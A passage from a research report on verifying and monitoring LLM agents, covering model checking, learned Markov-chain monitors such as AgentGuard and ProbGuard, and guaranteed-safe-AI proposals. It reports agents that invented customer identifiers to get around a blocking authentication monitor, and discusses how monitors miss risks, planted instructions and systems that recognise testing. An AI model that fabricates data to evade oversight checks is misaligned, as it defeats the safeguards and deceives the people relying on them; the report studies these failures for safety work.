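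Checking a safety requirement requires the upper bound. To show that a probability is below 0.01, the tool must discard less than 0.01 of the probability in total, which means an $\alpha$ of at least 0.998 for five tokens and about 0.99998 for 500. Raising $\alpha$ restores texts that pruning removed, which are likely to include rare violations. In a test with two new tokens and $\alpha = 0.9$, Gemma-2B's output leaned male with probability 0.004 when the cap was 9 tokens and 0.005 when it was 32,000, while the number of states rose from 499 to 9,637. Even the larger chain could have discarded up to 0.19 of the probability.

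Sampling whole replies takes less computation for the same requirement. If the true probability of a violation were 0.01 or more, the chance of finding none in 299 independent replies would be at most 5 per cent. The number of replies needed doesn't depend on their length. The pruned chain is still useful for listing the most likely violating texts with their exact probabilities.

### A language model that picks the actions

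If the model chooses actions in an MDP instead of writing free text, the number of states can be small. COOL-MC, the tool that checks trained networks with Storm, can treat a language model as a policy like any other. In Gross and colleagues' method, a template turns the state into a prompt, the model answers, and a parser extracts an action, using a default when it can't read the answer. The guarantee covers the template, model and parser together, so changing the template's wording requires a new check.

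They tested five small open models on three tasks. In one of them, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 by 4 cells with four holes. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of 0, but its chain has only four states, too few to reach the goal, which takes at least seven. A policy that always answers "UP" would produce such a chain, because the agent would slide back and forth along the top edge forever. That policy satisfies "never falls in" without reaching the goal, just as an agent that never finishes anything satisfied "always not breach".

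In a taxi task, three of the five models ran out of fuel with probability 1, and in a stock-trading task one went bankrupt with probability 0.15. The trained networks had probability 0 of either failure. The models that failed had a few billion parameters and untuned prompts, so their results are no guide to the larger models of 2026. The running times are more informative. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed over four hours for a lake task with 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit on the trading task.

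The study also removed the randomness that makes probabilistic requirements natural for language models. The software that ran the models didn't reveal their token probabilities, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds, and each state always produced the same action. Suppose a model in the reviewed agent's "working" state would rush in one case out of ten. With a fixed seed it either always proceeds, with a risk of 0.0125, or always rushes, with a risk of 0.05. The risk $x$ of the model that people would actually use satisfies

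$$x = 0.9\,(0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.2\,x) + 0.1 \times 0.05,$$

which gives about 0.017. Checking it would require the probability of each action in each state, either from the model itself or from repeated sampling.

### Learning a chain from a running agent

Both methods need a model of everything outside the language model, but nobody has such a model for an agent that edits code or moves through a house. Two projects from 2025 learn the model from logs instead.

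*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) places a monitor between an agent and its tools. The developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file. The monitor records each transition and updates an MDP, and Storm periodically computes quantities such as the highest probability of success. The monitor raises an alert if a value crosses a limit. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that uses 14 tools to fix bugs. In the learned model, the agent might have a 0.75 probability of searching the code base after forming a hypothesis and a 0.25 probability of looking for similar function calls.

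AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measured gains, false alarms or overhead. The choice of query also matters, because a maximum over schedulers describes the best agent that could act in the MDP, which may do better than the agent being monitored. In the MDP of the reviewed agent, for example, the maximum probability of reaching "done" is 0.9875, even if the monitored agent always rushes and succeeds with probability 0.95. The log also records how often the agent picks each tool, so a Markov chain with these frequencies would show how the monitored agent itself will do.

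*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first circulated as *Pro2Guard*, presents a monitor that uses a Markov chain learned from an agent's recorded runs, and reports measurements. Each state is a combination of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The program counts the transitions in the recorded runs and adds 1 to the count of every transition that an expert considers possible. For the earlier log of 300 visits to "working" without a breach, this gives a breach probability of $1/302 \approx 0.0033$ instead of 0. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from the current state onwards. If this is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

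The household experiments used GPT-4o-mini in a simulator, with 30 recorded runs per task:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes prevented | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% | | |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
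| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The last two columns follow from the first two, and would be equal for a monitor that stopped tasks at random. Stopping at $\theta = 0.9$ is therefore only somewhat better than chance at picking out the dangerous tasks. Warning the agent works far better, preventing about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes while reducing completed tasks by a fifth.

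Wang and Wei also tried the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that contains no language model. They measured how long before a traffic violation or collision the alarm came in seven scenarios, and how often it went off in runs that stayed safe:

| θ | Alarm if the predicted risk exceeds | Warning time | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
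| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which every safe run raises an alarm, so the alarm carries no information. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. A requirement of "below 0.01" corresponds to $\theta = 0.99$. Every run that triggers an alarm at 0.7 also triggers one at 0.99, so at 0.99 the monitor would have flagged every safe run.

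Overhead is a smaller problem. In the household tasks, recomputing the probabilities takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. Because the chain is fixed, the monitor can instead compute them once and store them, and each lookup then takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 states. The driving monitor needs about 100 milliseconds and doesn't have to run in every control cycle.

### Does the learned chain describe the agent?

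The prediction is about the chain, and applying it to the agent requires assumptions that the experiments only partly test. The easiest to check is whether there is enough data. For the household chains, a PAC guarantee that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Wang and Wei used 30 and say that they did not certify their models. Even with that guarantee, the error could be ten times the limit in "below 0.01". In the driving chains, a car stays in the same state with probability above 0.999 per step, so the same guarantee needs so much data that they used a weaker one.

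More data don't help if the states leave out something that matters, such as the two rejections after which the reviewed agent might become reckless. Suppose its probability of a breach per attempt then rises from 0.01 to 0.5. About 3.9 per cent of runs get that far. The overall risk is

$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.198) + 0.198^2 \times \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.034.$$

A chain learned from unlimited data, with a single "working" state, has an average breach rate of 0.027 and predicts the same overall risk, 0.034. An auditor who compares this prediction with the share of runs that end in a breach will find that the two match exactly. But after the second rejection, the one moment when an alarm would be useful, the true risk is 0.56 and the monitor still reports 0.034.

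*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) at least tests whether such a chain fits. It presents TraceToChain, which fits a Markov chain to an agent's logs and compares the time to success in the logs with the time the chain predicts. The test found no significant difference for any of the seven agent frameworks studied (the smallest p-value was 0.78). This is useful evidence for predictions about whole runs, but weaker evidence for an alarm in the middle of a run, because in the example 96 per cent of runs end before the agent turns reckless and the success times hardly change. A direct test would compare the agent's behaviour in the same state after different histories, such as the breach rate on first and third attempts. If the rates differ, the state needs to be split.

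The recorded runs must also resemble later runs. A situation that arises in 1 per cent of runs is missing from a sample of 30 with probability $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. Adding 1 to the count of every possible transition prevents an estimated risk of exactly 0, but the value that replaces it is a convention. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page creates situations that no ordinary log contains. ProbGuard's chain stays fixed after training, while AgentGuard keeps learning but adapts slowly if it gives all observations equal weight. For example, if the breach rate is 0.01 over 1,000 attempts and then 0.1 over the next 100, the overall frequency is only about 0.018.

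Finally, monitoring changes the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard learned its household chains from runs without warnings, so its prediction no longer applies once a warning appears in the prompt. In the experiments, warnings usually improved the agent's behaviour, but 14.07 per cent of tasks still ended unsafely, compared with 2.60 per cent when the monitor stopped the agent at the same threshold. Estimating how likely an agent is to stay safe after a warning requires runs with warnings.

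### Detectors that fail together

Some requirements can be checked without modelling what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent may send a file only if it contains no personal data, and two detectors check each file. If each detector misses personal data with probability 0.01, both miss it with probability 0.0001 if their errors are independent, but with probability 0.01 if they fail on the same files. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold whatever the correlation. Policies are written as rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases, and an optimiser searches for the joint distribution that makes a violation most likely. In 1986, Nilsson used linear programs to compute the same kind of bound for sentences supplied by an expert.

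Solko-Breslin and colleagues report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on benchmarks for agents that use a command line or other tools. The bound depends on the detectors' error rates, which someone has to measure on the kind of data the agent will handle. But an attacker can choose files that the detectors often misclassify.

### From a sentence to a formula

All these methods start from a formula, but the people responsible for an agent usually state their requirements in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. For example, "the agent breaks the rule with probability below 0.01" could refer to each action or to each task. If the agent has an independent 0.01 probability of breaking the rule on each action, it will break the rule at least once in a 100-action task with probability of about 0.63.

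One option is to have a language model translate the rule into a formula. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents, and they regard this translation as the bottleneck. Their main evidence is a benchmark for translating descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. If a translation is wrong, a checker can produce a valid proof of a statement that differs from the intended one.

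These figures come from a single benchmark and models that are no longer current. PDDL is not a temporal logic, so the figures apply to PCTL only by analogy. Dantas and colleagues give the claim their lowest certainty rating, as they do for seven of their nine main claims.

The review also shows how little of this research is probabilistic. Thirteen of the 38 studies rest on temporal logic, and one, ProbGuard, on a probabilistic model. The true number is somewhat higher, because the original search had gaps. When three of the reviewers repeated it, they found ten suitable studies that it had missed, AgentGuard among them. (The review also gives ProbGuard's completion rate as 80.4 per cent at one point. That is its share of the unmonitored agent's completions. The rate itself was 47.74 per cent.)

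### What an agent does after a refusal

Even when a monitor correctly blocks forbidden actions, an agent may still fail to complete its tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues point to a study of agents that handle customers' transactions using the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When they could not use the proper route, they invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check, and when the monitor blocked those too, they invented others.

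The original study calls this the verifier tax. Nobody has replicated the numbers, and weak models may account for part of them, since an agent that can't do the task will also score below 5 per cent. Agent-C, another system in the review, had the opposite result. When the model writes a forbidden action, Agent-C steers it towards a permitted one. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. ProbGuard's warnings, which leave the agent free to find another way, similarly reduced completions far less than stopping it did.

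Dantas and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. A language model learns from texts in which refusals by a monitor are rare, so each refusal takes it further from familiar situations. It then makes more mistakes, which lead to further refusals. If this is right, any model of the agent should have a separate state to represent the risk after a refusal, and a chain learned from unblocked runs can't contain that state.

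### Guaranteed safe AI

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) describes monitors such as AgentGuard as local safeguards. It finds no connection between requirements, simulation, operational evidence and material an auditor can use. The most ambitious plan for such a connection, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), predates the monitors. It proposes that a safety claim about a powerful AI system should have three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, possibly of a probability bound, that anyone can check. Joseph Halpern, whose logics of belief appear earlier in this report, is a co-author. In the running example, the transition table is the world model, $\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.02}[\mathrm{F}\ \text{breach}]$ is the specification, and Storm or Caesar is the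 verifier.

One argument for the plan is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while a test covers only those that someone thought of. A capable system may behave differently in untested situations, or recognise that it is being tested. People can also check a proof without trusting the system that found it, as with Caesar's invariants and the neural certificates for controllers. The same AI progress that creates the danger could therefore supply the proofs, and perhaps also drafts of the world model, which people could inspect and correct piece by piece. The assumptions behind a claim of safety would then be written down, so critics could challenge them one at a time.

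The British research agency ARIA took up the idea in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI agent act in a particular field, such as running an energy network, only within limits the gatekeeper has verified.

Critics mainly doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that at best we can prove things about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Nobody can model in enough detail how a molecule affects a human body or how a message affects a crowd, and even with such a model, nobody could measure the starting conditions. Critics also doubt the specification. "Harm" has no accepted definition in terms of a model's variables, and the translation results show how easily a formal translation can miss the intended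 meaning.

A partial answer is to use a robust MDP, which only needs sets that contain the true probabilities. A proof that holds for the worst case in those sets also holds for the real system. This works for an energy network, where engineers already rely on models with known tolerances. For an agent with access to the open internet, sets wide enough to be safe would include probabilities under which almost any action ends badly, so the verifier would approve nothing. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many valuable uses of AI resemble the energy network.

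### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) replace the single world model with many hypotheses and a credence for each. Before every action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio and colleagues base this estimate on a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic, because an average over all hypotheses can be too low. For the auditor who was undecided between an agent that always proceeds and one that always rushes, the average probability of a breach was 0.03125, but the probability is 0.05 if the agent rushes.

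How implausible must a hypothesis be before the guardrail may ignore it? Let $h$ be the true hypothesis, with prior $P(h)$, and let $D$ be the data so far. If $h$ generates the data, then $1/P(h \mid D)$ is a supermartingale, although evidence can still count against the truth by bad luck. It starts at $1/P(h)$. By Doob's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/(\delta P(h))$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

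$$P(h \mid D) > \delta\, P(h) \quad \text{at all times.}$$

A guardrail can discard every hypothesis whose posterior probability has fallen to $\delta$ times its prior or lower, and use the highest risk under any remaining hypothesis as its estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it never discards the true hypothesis, so its estimate is never below the true risk. The observations need not be independent, so this guarantee also holds for an agent whose situation keeps changing.

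With priors of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.05$, the auditor's estimate stays at 0.05 until the credence that the agent rushes has fallen to 0.025, which takes 95 runs without a breach. The estimate then drops to 0.0125.

The guarantee requires the truth to be among the hypotheses, with a positive prior. Even then, no amount of data on an agent's past behaviour can rule out that it will misbehave when it can do something new. For example, one hypothesis is that the agent behaves perfectly until it first gains access to a bank account and then empties it. Before that day, this hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations as the hypothesis that the agent is honest, so the ratio of their credences never changes. The guardrail will keep the hypothesis and block access to the account. This is arguably right, since the data don't distinguish the two agents. But similar hypotheses exist for every new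 action, and a guardrail that gives them all substantial weight allows nothing new. The theorem doesn't determine how much prior credence they deserve, so whoever sets the priors has to judge that.

Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution and the computation of the credences among their open problems. The auditor can compute credences for two hypotheses in one line of arithmetic, but exact credences are infeasible to compute for a space of hypotheses rich enough to contain the truth about a modern agent. A neural network that approximates them may make errors that the theorem does not account for. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build systems of this kind.

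By 2026 neither approach had produced a guarantee for a general-purpose agent. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing system gives a formally grounded guarantee for an agent's whole task. The verified systems in their review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task can take hundreds.
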